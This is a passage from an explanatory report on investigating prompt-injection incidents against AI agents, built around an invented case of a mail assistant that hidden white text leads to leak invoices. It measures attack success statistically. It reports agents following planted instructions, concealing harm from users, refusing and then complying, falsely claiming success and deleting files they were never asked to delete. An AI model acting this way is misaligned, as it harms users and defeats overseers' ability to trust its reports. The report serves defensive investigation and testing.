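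If the firm rents the whole assistant, the vendor's software assembles the context, and the firm may never see it. A TechRadar contributor notes that the vendor keeps the record of a hosted agent's steps, while the customer has the audit logs of its own identity, cloud and data services. From those logs, the firm can tell that the assistant created a public link, but not what it had read just before.

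ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop's participants wanted customers to settle this in advance through contracts with audit rights, incident notices and commitments to provide evidence. A small firm may have little power to negotiate such terms, but it can at least ask before buying whether it can export full records of each run. If it can't, it can limit the assistant's permissions.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

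An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence, whether or not an attacker tells it to. The assistant in the invented incident used an ordinary tool to move the supplier's message to the bin. The same tool could have removed the three invoices from the "sent" folder, which would have left the firm with no record of them if it kept no other record of outgoing mail.

The surrounding software should therefore write the log, and store it under an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach. To make changes detectable, it can link the entries with hashes. If r_n is the nth entry and H is the hash function, the software stores

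h_n = H(h_(n−1), r_n)

with each entry. If someone changes or deletes an earlier entry, the hashes after it no longer match. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. Under the October guidance, operators should plan for monitor outages and tampering, and confirm that logging works before restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

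If the clerk asked the assistant what it did that morning, it would generate an answer from whatever was in its context, which might still include the attacker's instructions or might contain nothing about the earlier run. TechRadar's contributor advises treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and checking it against the log of the system that received the action. If the assistant reports sending one invoice, the mail server's log will show whether it sent three. An investigator who uses a language model to read the logs should give it no tools, because the logs also contain the hostile message.

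### The records in the invented incident

These details are also invented. The mail server's log shows that the assistant's account sent three invoices to an unfamiliar address at 9:14. The tool-call log links those messages to the fourth step of one run. The saved context for that step includes the supplier's message, labeled as coming from outside the firm, and the white text contains a request for the invoices. Neither the clerk's request nor the operator's instructions mention sending anything, and the memory log shows that the context contained no saved rules.

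This is strong evidence that the hidden text was the source, because nothing else in the context asked for the action. Re-executions with and without the white text could strengthen it. With a record missing, the firm would know much less:

| Missing record | What the firm could no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Context at each step | Whether the white text reached the model or the software removed it first |
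| Original message and its origin | Who sent the text, and whether it was hidden from the clerk |
| Raw model output | Whether the model requested three invoices or a software bug added some |
| Tool calls and results | Which invoices left the firm, and whether the public link really exists |
| Memory reads and writes | Whether an earlier attack had prepared this one, and which later runs loaded the new rule |
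| Identity and permissions | Whether the clerk or the assistant created the link, if both used the same account |
| Model version and settings | Whether new trials say anything about the system that failed |

The firm can act before it has all the records. The file service's log is enough to find the public link and close it, whatever caused the assistant to create it.

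## Classifying what a single run did

Once the firm has the records of a run, it has to classify the outcome. A language model system given a hostile message might ignore it, refuse to go on, produce unusable output, keep running until it hits a limit, try to follow the message's instructions and fail, or carry them out. The firm needs fixed categories for these outcomes before it can count them. Researchers have already worked out many of the necessary distinctions for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with rules for scoring each run.

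### How benchmarks score a run

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested agents on simulated mail, banking, travel and chat tools. They hid an attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly write it, such as in the body of an email. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as summarising one day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. After the run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, using the agent's answer and the state of the simulated applications before and after. A second function checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Three measures follow:

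- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

By these definitions, no run can count towards both utility under attack and the attack success rate. If utility under attack is 60% and the attack success rate is 15%, neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted in the other 25% of runs. The agent may have refused, produced garbage, got stuck or failed because the task was too hard. A defender has to separate these cases because they need different remedies.

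AgentDojo's original results are out of date, but researchers still use its method. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models and determines success from the final state and the record of tool calls. AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. If an agent can't achieve the goal even when its user asks, a failed attack is poor evidence that the agent resisted.

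### Starting an attack and completing it

Agents often start to follow an attacker's instructions but fail to carry them out. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use websites and found that attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often struggled to complete the attacker's goals. They call this "security by incompetence".

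*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) measured both stages on agents that operate a whole computer. A script checked whether the agent had done the harm, and a language model read the record of the run to decide whether the agent had tried to. GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. On a copy of a web forum, it completed 90% of the attacks that involved tampering with data. It attempted 88% of those that involved stealing data but completed none. Deleting a file can take one command, but to steal one the agent has to find it, copy its contents and post them somewhere.

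A more capable model may manage those extra steps. In later tests, where the agent had to reach the hostile text on its own, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 83% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a test of agents that act in the physical world, reports that attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 94% at the high one. None of the models refused in any run. Better models can also be harder to mislead, as the lower figure for Opus 4.6 suggests, so capability alone doesn't determine the result.

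Other recent benchmarks check two things about each run. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software tasks with hostile text planted in files and program output. A program checked for concrete traces of harm, such as altered credentials, and a language model judged whether the hostile text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions.

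| Benchmark | What counts as a success | Range across the systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, attempts | The agent tries to reach the attacker's goal | 14.1% to 92.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, completed attacks | The agent reaches the goal in at least one of three runs | 7.6% to 66.2% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | The agent takes the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hides it | 0.5% to 8.5% |
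| Nguyen and colleagues, model judge | The hostile text influences what the agent does or decides | 3.2% to 41.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, software check | The run leaves a concrete trace of the attack | 5.6% to 36.2% |
| *When Coding Agents Get Arms* | The agent reaches an unsafe state | 72.2% to 94.3% |

The tasks, attacks and models differ, so these rows don't rank the benchmarks by danger. The rates also depend heavily on how they are defined. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues count an attack as a failure if it did its harm but left a clue in the reply. They also divide successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for scoring. Of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

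### Six outcome classes and four marks

The benchmarks don't share a single list of outcomes. The six classes below are a working synthesis of their distinctions, not an established standard.

| Outcome class | What the records show |
|---|---|
| No effect | The system handles the user's task as it would have without the hostile or malformed input |
| Refusal or warning | The system declines some or all of the task, or completes it and warns the user |
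| Broken output | The output is garbled, or the software can't parse or execute it |
| Runaway output or exhausted resources | The system keeps generating text or calling tools until it reaches a limit |
| Attack followed but stopped or failed | The system starts to do what the hostile text asks but doesn't reach the attacker's goal |
| Attack followed and completed | The system reaches the attacker's goal |

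Each run gets one class. If several fit, the investigator should choose the one furthest down the table, so a run in which the model refuses and then sends the invoices anyway is a completed attack. The investigator has to write down the attacker's goal before scoring. If a message contains several demands, as the one to the mail assistant did, the investigator can score each demand separately.

Records of a stopped attack should include what stopped it. Liao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks its user to confirm important actions. When they counted an attack as a failure if a confirmation request would have let the user stop it, 7.6% of attacks succeeded. When they simulated a user who approved everything, 30.9% succeeded. An attack that fails only because a person is paying attention leaves a different risk from one that the software always blocks.

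The outcome class doesn't fully describe the damage, so each run also needs four marks:

- **User's task:** whether the system completed it.
- **Harm:** whether the run harmed confidentiality (someone saw data they shouldn't have), integrity (someone altered data without permission) or availability (people couldn't use their data or system).
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the effect.
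- **Persistent state:** whether the run left anything that outlasts it and can influence later runs.

The original run of the mail assistant was a completed attack. The invoices and the public link harmed confidentiality, and the new rule, which is persistent state, harmed the integrity of the assistant's memory. The firm can close the link but can't undo the disclosure of the invoices, so it should record whether each action can be reversed.

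A run can complete the user's task and still be compromised. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and the same judge found it compromised in 26.3%. Those figures add up to 120.6%, so at least 20.6% of the runs must have been both completed and compromised. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task.

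The harm mark also covers damage that occurs without an attacker. *CONTRA* (2026) describes assistants that interpreted vague instructions in extreme ways and deleted large numbers of files or messages the user never asked them to delete.

### Malformed input and runaway output

Most chat models use reserved control tokens to mark where one party's text ends and another's begins. The surrounding software should convert everything a user types into ordinary tokens, including text that looks like one of these markers. If it doesn't, the model may receive a user's text in the position reserved for the operator's instructions, which can help an attack succeed. The software may also fail before the model runs, as in the vLLM crash caused by picture markers.

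A model's vocabulary can also contain tokens that hardly ever appeared in its training text, for example because engineers built the vocabulary from a different collection of documents. The model has learned very little about these tokens, so an input that contains one can cause it to produce garbled or unrelated text. A run that fails this way usually belongs in the broken output class.

Excessive length is harder to classify. Every model has a maximum context length, and software that receives too much text may return an error or silently drop some of it. If it drops the oldest text first, it may remove the operator's rules and keep a stranger's message. The reply can then look normal even though the assistant worked without its rules. An investigator can detect this only by checking the context the model actually received.

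In endless generation, the model never produces the token that ends its output. In repetitive text, each repetition can make the next one more likely, so the model may continue until the software cuts it off. Agents can also repeat whole steps. According to *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), denial-of-service attacks can trap web agents in infinite loops.

Loops become expensive quickly because an agent's context grows with every step. If the first context has c tokens and each later step adds d, then n steps process

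n × c + d × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens of input in total. With the 10,000 and 2,000 tokens used earlier to estimate the size of a log, 20 steps process 580,000 tokens and 100 steps process 10.9 million. Five times as many steps therefore process nearly nineteen times as much text, although some providers charge less for text that they have recently processed.

An attacker can make an agent produce excessive output or keep calling tools. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a collection of research summaries from a maker of testing software, describes a malicious add-on for the agent OpenClaw. The add-on's instructions require very long outputs, and a bundled script keeps the agent calling tools. Because the hostile instructions call for this behaviour, such a run counts as a completed attack that harms availability. A loop that starts without any instruction to continue is runaway output.

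The input that exhausts a server may not be in the failed run's records. Promptfoo describes an attack on the scheduler that divides a server's memory among users' requests. This attack can cause severe delays or make the service unavailable, so another user's run may time out even though its own context is harmless. The investigator should check the server's load before blaming the text in that run.

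### Refusals that deny service

Refusing a hostile instruction protects the user, but an attacker may want the model to refuse the whole task. Promptfoo summarises an attack called TabooRAG, in which the attacker plants one document in the collection that a system searches before it answers. The document makes the model refuse harmless questions. It doesn't need an explicit instruction to do this, because it exploits how the model was trained to avoid dangerous subjects.

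If the supplier's message led the mail assistant to refuse to summarise the inbox, the clerk would also lose the summary of every other message. A better response would be to leave out the suspicious message, warn the clerk and summarise the rest. Both responses belong to the refusal class, but they get different marks for the user's task and for availability.

Debenedetti and colleagues interpret utility under attack as a measure of resistance to denial of service. Most models in their 2024 tests lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the judge found Claude Haiku 4.5 compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one. Explicit refusals don't explain that loss, since Haiku refused in 0.1% of runs and no model refused in more than 1.0%. Counting only refusals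 and completed attacks would miss most of the lost work.

### Errors in classification

An investigator who reads only the final reply can miss the harm. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the assistant returns an ordinary-looking list of emails and the user misses the deadline. An investigator judging by that reply would put the run in the "no effect" class. *CONTRA* also describes assistants that claimed to have solved a task despite errors, so a reply that reports success isn't good evidence that the user's task succeeded.

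A refusal in the reply can be just as misleading. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) describes an agent that apologises, says it can't help write an abusive comment, and then starts to log in to post one. This usually happened after a technical problem, such as a failed login. Software that searches for phrases like "I can't assist" would count such a run as a refusal.

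The investigator has to classify the whole run because an agent can refuse a risky request at first and comply later. *Harness Matters* (2026) describes the agent Skyvern 1.0 filling in a job application that also asks for a credit card number. On its first attempt, the agent recognises the request as risky and leaves the field empty, so a test that stopped there would have recorded a refusal. But the agent doesn't notice that it has submitted the form successfully, so it keeps filling it in again. On later attempts it dismisses the card field as irrelevant, then treats it as necessary, and finally enters the number.

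A model can also look safe because it lacks skill. Nguyen and colleagues report a compromise rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest of any model they tested. They warn against treating the model as robust, because many of its runs ended when they reached a spending limit. The software check found traces of an attack in 11.4% of its runs. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found a similar problem with jailbreaks that disguise a request, for example with a code. A model may give a harmless answer because it can't understand the request, so a low success rate can reflect poor comprehension.

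Language models make errors as judges too. Nguyen and colleagues had people label 219 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compared the two sets of labels where possible:

| People's label | Runs | The judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent complied with the attack | 60 | 24 (40.0%) |
| The agent recognised the attack and refused | 34 | 4 (11.8%) |
| The attack had no effect | 117 | 9 (7.7%) |

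The judge, GPT-4o-mini, therefore missed 24 of the 60 compromised runs. This probably overstates how often it would be wrong on ordinary runs, because the researchers deliberately included 100 runs on which different judges had disagreed. But the judge was also inconsistent. When it judged a separate set of 388 runs again with the same input, it agreed with its earlier verdict only 90.2% of the time. A majority vote of three models from different companies did much better, finding about 95% of the runs that people labelled as compromised.

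A judge's verdict can also depend on how the investigator describes the attack. Hong and colleagues found that one automated judge could classify identical outputs differently when they changed the description of the harmful behaviour. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that hostile text that is good at misleading the agent may also mislead a model judge that reads it. If the firm uses a judge, it should save the judge's version, instructions and input along with the verdict.

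Checks written in ordinary software avoid these problems but make other errors. Nguyen and colleagues scored runs with both a software check and a judge, and the two disagreed on 10.8% of runs. In about three quarters of the disagreements, only the judge found a compromise. A manual review of 50 cases suggested that the agent had usually started to follow the attack without leaving the trace that the software looked for. In the remaining disagreements, only the software reported a compromise, often because the agent had taken an action for the user that resembled the attack. A sensible arrangement is to use software checks for completed attacks, a judge for attempts, and a person to review the runs on which they disagree.

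### Twenty new runs of the supplier's message

All the figures in this part are invented. The firm restores the saved context and runs the assistant on the supplier's message 20 times with simulated tools, which return realistic results but can't send real mail. An engineer resets the assistant's memory before each run so that a rule saved in one run can't influence the next. The attacker's goal for this test is to get at least one invoice to the outside address.

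| Outcome class | What the assistant did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Summarised the mail normally | 9 |
| Refusal or warning | Refused because of the message | 3 |
| Broken output | Made invalid tool calls unrelated to the attack | 2 |
| Runaway output or exhausted resources | Repeated the same steps until the software stopped it | 1 |
| Attack followed but stopped or failed | Tried to send invoices, but the attachments were too large | 3 |
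| Attack followed and completed | Sent invoices to the outside address | 2 |

The attack succeeded in 2 of the 20 runs, or 10%, but the assistant followed it in 5, or 25%. Twenty runs are too few to estimate either rate precisely. A check for sent invoices alone would count the other 18 runs as safe, but the assistant worked normally in only 9 of them.

Nothing in the assistant or its rules stopped the three failed attempts, so an attacker might succeed by asking for one invoice at a time. The real mail server accepted three invoices in the original run, so the simulated server may be stricter than the real one. The engineer should compare the attachments and the size limits to check. If the simulated server is stricter, some or all of these runs could have been completed attacks on the real system.

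Four of the five runs that followed the attack also saved the rule to trust the sender. Only two runs sent invoices, so at least two of the three failed attempts must have saved the rule. After such a run on the real system, the assistant would have started its next task with the attacker's rule in its memory, even though no invoice had left the firm.

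## Measuring how often a prompt succeeds

In this invented example, the supplier's message caused the system to leak invoices in 2 of the firm's 20 replays. The firm needs to use that count to estimate the risk from the next hostile message and from fifty more after it.

### What one trial can show

Selvi's *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (2024), a post for the security company NCC Group, explains why testers cannot test for prompt injection the way they test for SQL injection. A database is deterministic, so one crafted input can show whether a website is vulnerable. Selvi sent an application a prompt injection meant to make it always answer "Secure". It answered "Insecure", so a tester used to databases might have called it safe, but the attack worked when Selvi repeated the same input. The security company Pangea saw the same behavior in a 2025 contest with nearly 330,000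 attempts, where failed attempts could later succeed with identical content, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

An attack that succeeds with probability p fails on a single attempt with probability 1 − p, so an attack that works 90% of the time still fails on average once in ten attempts. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. At the 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates above 95%.

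One success proves that the attack can work, but it could be a fluke. The firm should leave the original run out of its estimate of the success rate. It is investigating that run only because the attack succeeded, so counting it would bias the estimate upward, from 2 in 20 to 3 in 21.

Even an apparent success needs checking. Selvi warns that a model asked to reveal its hidden instructions may generate fake ones, which can lead a tester to report a leak that didn't happen.

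### The success rate and its margin of error

If an attack reaches a stated goal in x of n runs, the estimate of its success rate p is p̂ = x/n. The result has to name the goal because the rate depends on it. In the same 20 runs, the rate is 10% for sending an invoice and 20% for saving the attacker's rule.

The true rate could be some way from 10%. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, and the Wilson interval suits small samples:

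(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p̂ = 0.10 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 3% to 30%. If the firm repeated the whole 20-run experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would give −3% to 23% here, which includes impossible negative rates.

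More runs narrow the interval around the estimated success rate, but slowly. Twenty successes in 200 runs would give an interval of about 7% to 15%. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will show no successes.

### The chance of at least one success

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each attempt fails with probability 1 − p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

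1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the attacker sends the firm fifty messages like the supplier's, and the assistant reads each one in a separate run. If p = 10%, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. If p = 2.8%, the lower end of the interval before rounding, it is still about 76%. So the firm can conclude that the assistant is unlikely to resist all fifty, even though it knows the rate only very roughly.

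### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. This often isn't true.

A cache can make many attempts count as one. Some services save their reply to a request and return it whenever they receive an identical request. Fifty copies of the message then give one random result, and the chance that any of them succeeds stays at 10%. A fixed random seed can have the same effect. Other caches save only the model's calculations for the beginning of a text. The model still generates a new reply each time, so these caches don't affect the test. An engineer who gets 20 identical outputs should find out which kind of cache the service uses.

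When a prompt's success rate differs between targets, putting the average rate into the formula for repeated attempts overstates the chance of success against a randomly chosen target. Suppose one wording works 20% of the time at half of all firms and never at the other half, perhaps because their software removes white text. The average rate is 10%, but an attacker who sends fifty copies to a randomly chosen firm has only about a 50% chance of success, because half the firms are immune.

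An attacker who learns from failures raises p, so the formula understates the risk if the estimate of p comes from his first attempts. The mail assistant's memory can also help him, because his next message may be more likely to work once the assistant has saved the rule to trust his address.

Jailbreaks often take several messages, each building on the model's last reply. SpecterOps' *This One Weird Trick* (2025) describes a testing tool that sends five escalating prompts by default. These are five steps of one attack, so a tester should count the whole conversation as one attempt.

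Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, counted attempts differently in its November 2026 competition, where each message was an attempt. Participants sent 5.7 million messages trying to get models to misbehave, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of them succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all. Many of them may have given up early, but skill probably also differed a great deal. The 2.8% therefore doesn't describe any particular attacker's chances.

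### From one message to a class of attacks

Replaying the supplier's message 20 times estimates how often that message succeeds with that model and that context. Another 2,000 replays would not show how well the assistant resists hidden instructions in general. To measure that, the firm needs a sample of different messages.

Suppose the firm can afford 100 runs and wants the average success rate across many possible wordings. If it tests m wordings r times each, the standard error of its estimate, which is its typical size of error, is

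√(B/m + W/(m × r))

B is the variance of the true rates between wordings, and W is the average of p(1 − p) across them. For an invented class of attacks in which half the wordings work 20% of the time and the rest never work, B is 0.01 and W is 0.08:

| How the firm spends 100 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 10.4 percentage points |
| 5 wordings, 20 runs each | 5.3 percentage points |
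| 50 wordings, 2 runs each | 3.2 percentage points |

Testing more wordings with fewer repeats of each gives a better estimate of the average success rate. Finding the most dangerous wording takes more repeats, so the firm can test many wordings first and then rerun the ones that succeeded. It should estimate the success rate of each of those wordings from the reruns alone, because some will have succeeded the first time by luck.

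The variants of a prompt also have to differ in more than wording. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested each version against three attacks it had not seen. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 11 of 40 against the other version.

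The researchers suspect that the tools found a few tricks and kept rewording them. One trick is to tell the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools had checks to force variety, but the checks compared wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The 95% intervals for the two retrained versions (33% to 63% and 16% to 43%) overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried.

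For the mail assistant, the firm should first list attack techniques, such as hidden text, a forged reply from a colleague or instructions inside an attachment. It should then write several messages for each technique and report each technique's success rate as well as the average. An attacker can choose the technique that works best, so a low average doesn't make the assistant safe if one technique succeeds half the time.

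An interval doesn't account for attack techniques missing from the list tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Its Auto Mode uses an automatic safety check instead of asking the user for permission. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded.

If no attack succeeds in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success probability p is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is about 0.05 at that value. For 720 runs, the limit is about 0.4%. If those runs are ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, and the repeats of a scenario always turn out alike, the test contains only 72 independent results and the limit is about 4%.

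The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a new attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs. Without giving any harmful instructions, his website led the agent to unpack an archive and run a script of its own in the unpacked folder. One of Rehberger's files in that folder had the same name as a standard software component, so the script loaded his file instead. The earlier zero may have been accurate for the 72 scenarios, which didn't include this attack.

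### Published results for repeated attempts

Few developers publish results for repeated attempts. In mid-2026, the news site VentureBeat found such figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no published prompt injection tests for Google's Gemini 3 models.

On an older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The estimate for ten is close to the observed rate, but the estimate for a hundred is far too high, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

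Anthropic retired its Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models were at or near the maximum score, according to its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5. The replacement benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked well across different models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks.

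All runs in the table below used extended thinking, in which the model generates reasoning before it acts. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from an earlier report by VentureBeat, and the other rows come from Anthropic. The last column applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

| Model and setting | Added safeguards | Success per attempt | Broken at least once | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
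| Claude Opus 5, new benchmark | None | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new benchmark | Any built into the public service | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | None | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 67% |
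| Claude Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 | 0% |

The probes inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The formula overstates the result in every row where an attack succeeded. The reason is clearest in the graphical interface results, where Opus 5 failed in about 15 of 2,800 attempts. All of those failures came from one scenario, where its failure rate was about 7.5%. It had no failures in the other 13 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. An operator whose system resembles the weak scenario should plan for a failure rate of 7.5% rather than the average of 0.54%.

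The setting affects the success rate at least as much as the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, while on a graphical interface the success rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%, even with safeguards on.

Some of these figures may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the attacking software in the coding and graphical tests had trained on the same scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic was also comparing its own models with competitors', so independent results are better evidence for rankings.

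Gray Swan's tracker measures how often attackers break a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was 94.3%. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 attacks were all different, so the rates don't show what happens when an attacker sends one message 15 times.

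A different set of tests can give very different results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), published by the security company Alice, tested eight leading models on 147 workplace scenarios, and every model failed on most of them. Alice sells protection, so it has some interest in making its tests hard, but its scenarios may also resemble office work more closely. The firm can't take p for its mail assistant from any of these results, so it has to measure p itself.

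### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If an attack succeeds once in 100,000 runs, an attacker who writes to all of a vendor's million mailboxes should succeed about ten times. But a test of 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of producing no successes.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from smaller samples. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one output sampled for that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. If users send n different prompts with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one failure is

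1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with a separate rate for each prompt. A few prompts with unusually high rates often account for most of the risk, so the researchers forecast the highest rates in a larger sample.

Let Q(n) be the rate that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, statistical theory allows only three shapes for the extreme end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for a transformed version of the rates, which leads to

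−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

The ten highest rates in the test are used to estimate the constants C and s. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a rate of 0.1%, and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. The values of −ln Q are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.07, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach about 4.6%. One in 100,000 should reach about 13%, although no rate in the test was close to that.

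The researchers tested this on prompts that requested instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual rate. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 prompts, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed rates, was wrong by a factor of about 300. It also underestimated the highest rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

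These results are impressive for behaviour that never appeared in the test, but the method's assumptions fit a mail assistant poorly:

- **Measurable small rates.** In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific output directly from token probabilities. Many different series of tool calls can send an invoice, so the firm would have to count successes instead. In 100 runs, a message with a rate of 0.1% shows no success 90% of the time. When Jones and colleagues did count outputs, they sampled at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, a million in all. They correctly predicted whether the highest rate would pass 50% in 75% of cases.
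- **The same kind of prompts.** The test prompts and the later ones must come from the same distribution. Rehberger's attack was of a new kind, and no extrapolation from the 72 scenarios would have forecast it.
- **Attackers who don't adapt.** The method covers people who send more prompts of the same sort. It doesn't cover someone who studies the replies and improves his attack.
- **A stable extreme.** With only ten data points, one odd prompt can change the forecast considerably. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to samples about a thousand times larger than the original.

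Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure small rates with fewer samples. The tester makes the unwanted output more likely, for example by changing the sampling settings, and then corrects for the change by weighting each failure by P/R, where P is the output's probability under the normal settings and R is its probability under the altered ones. If the altered settings make a certain harmful output 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method requires token probabilities, which not every model service provides.

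Another approach, from the simulation of rare events, is to split the attack into stages. In the invented replays, the assistant began to follow the message in 5 of 20 runs and sent invoices in 2 of those 5. Multiplying the two shares gives the same 10%. If the second stage were much rarer, the engineer could save the state of each of the five runs when the assistant began to follow the message, then continue each run 100 times with fresh random draws. This would give 500 trials of the second stage without repeating the first. But all 500 would start from the same five saved states, so the result could still be far off if those states were unusual.

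## Naming the cause and rating the severity

The firm now knows what its assistant did and roughly how often the same message would work again. It also needs to name the cause and rate the severity in order to report the incident, compare it with others or decide how urgent it is. Neither task has a settled standard. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

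### What the main taxonomies classify

Several organisations publish lists of what can go wrong with AI systems. The lists below all include prompt injection or something close to it, but each classifies a different kind of thing.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for language model applications, 2025 edition | Weaknesses in applications built on a model | What should developers check first? |
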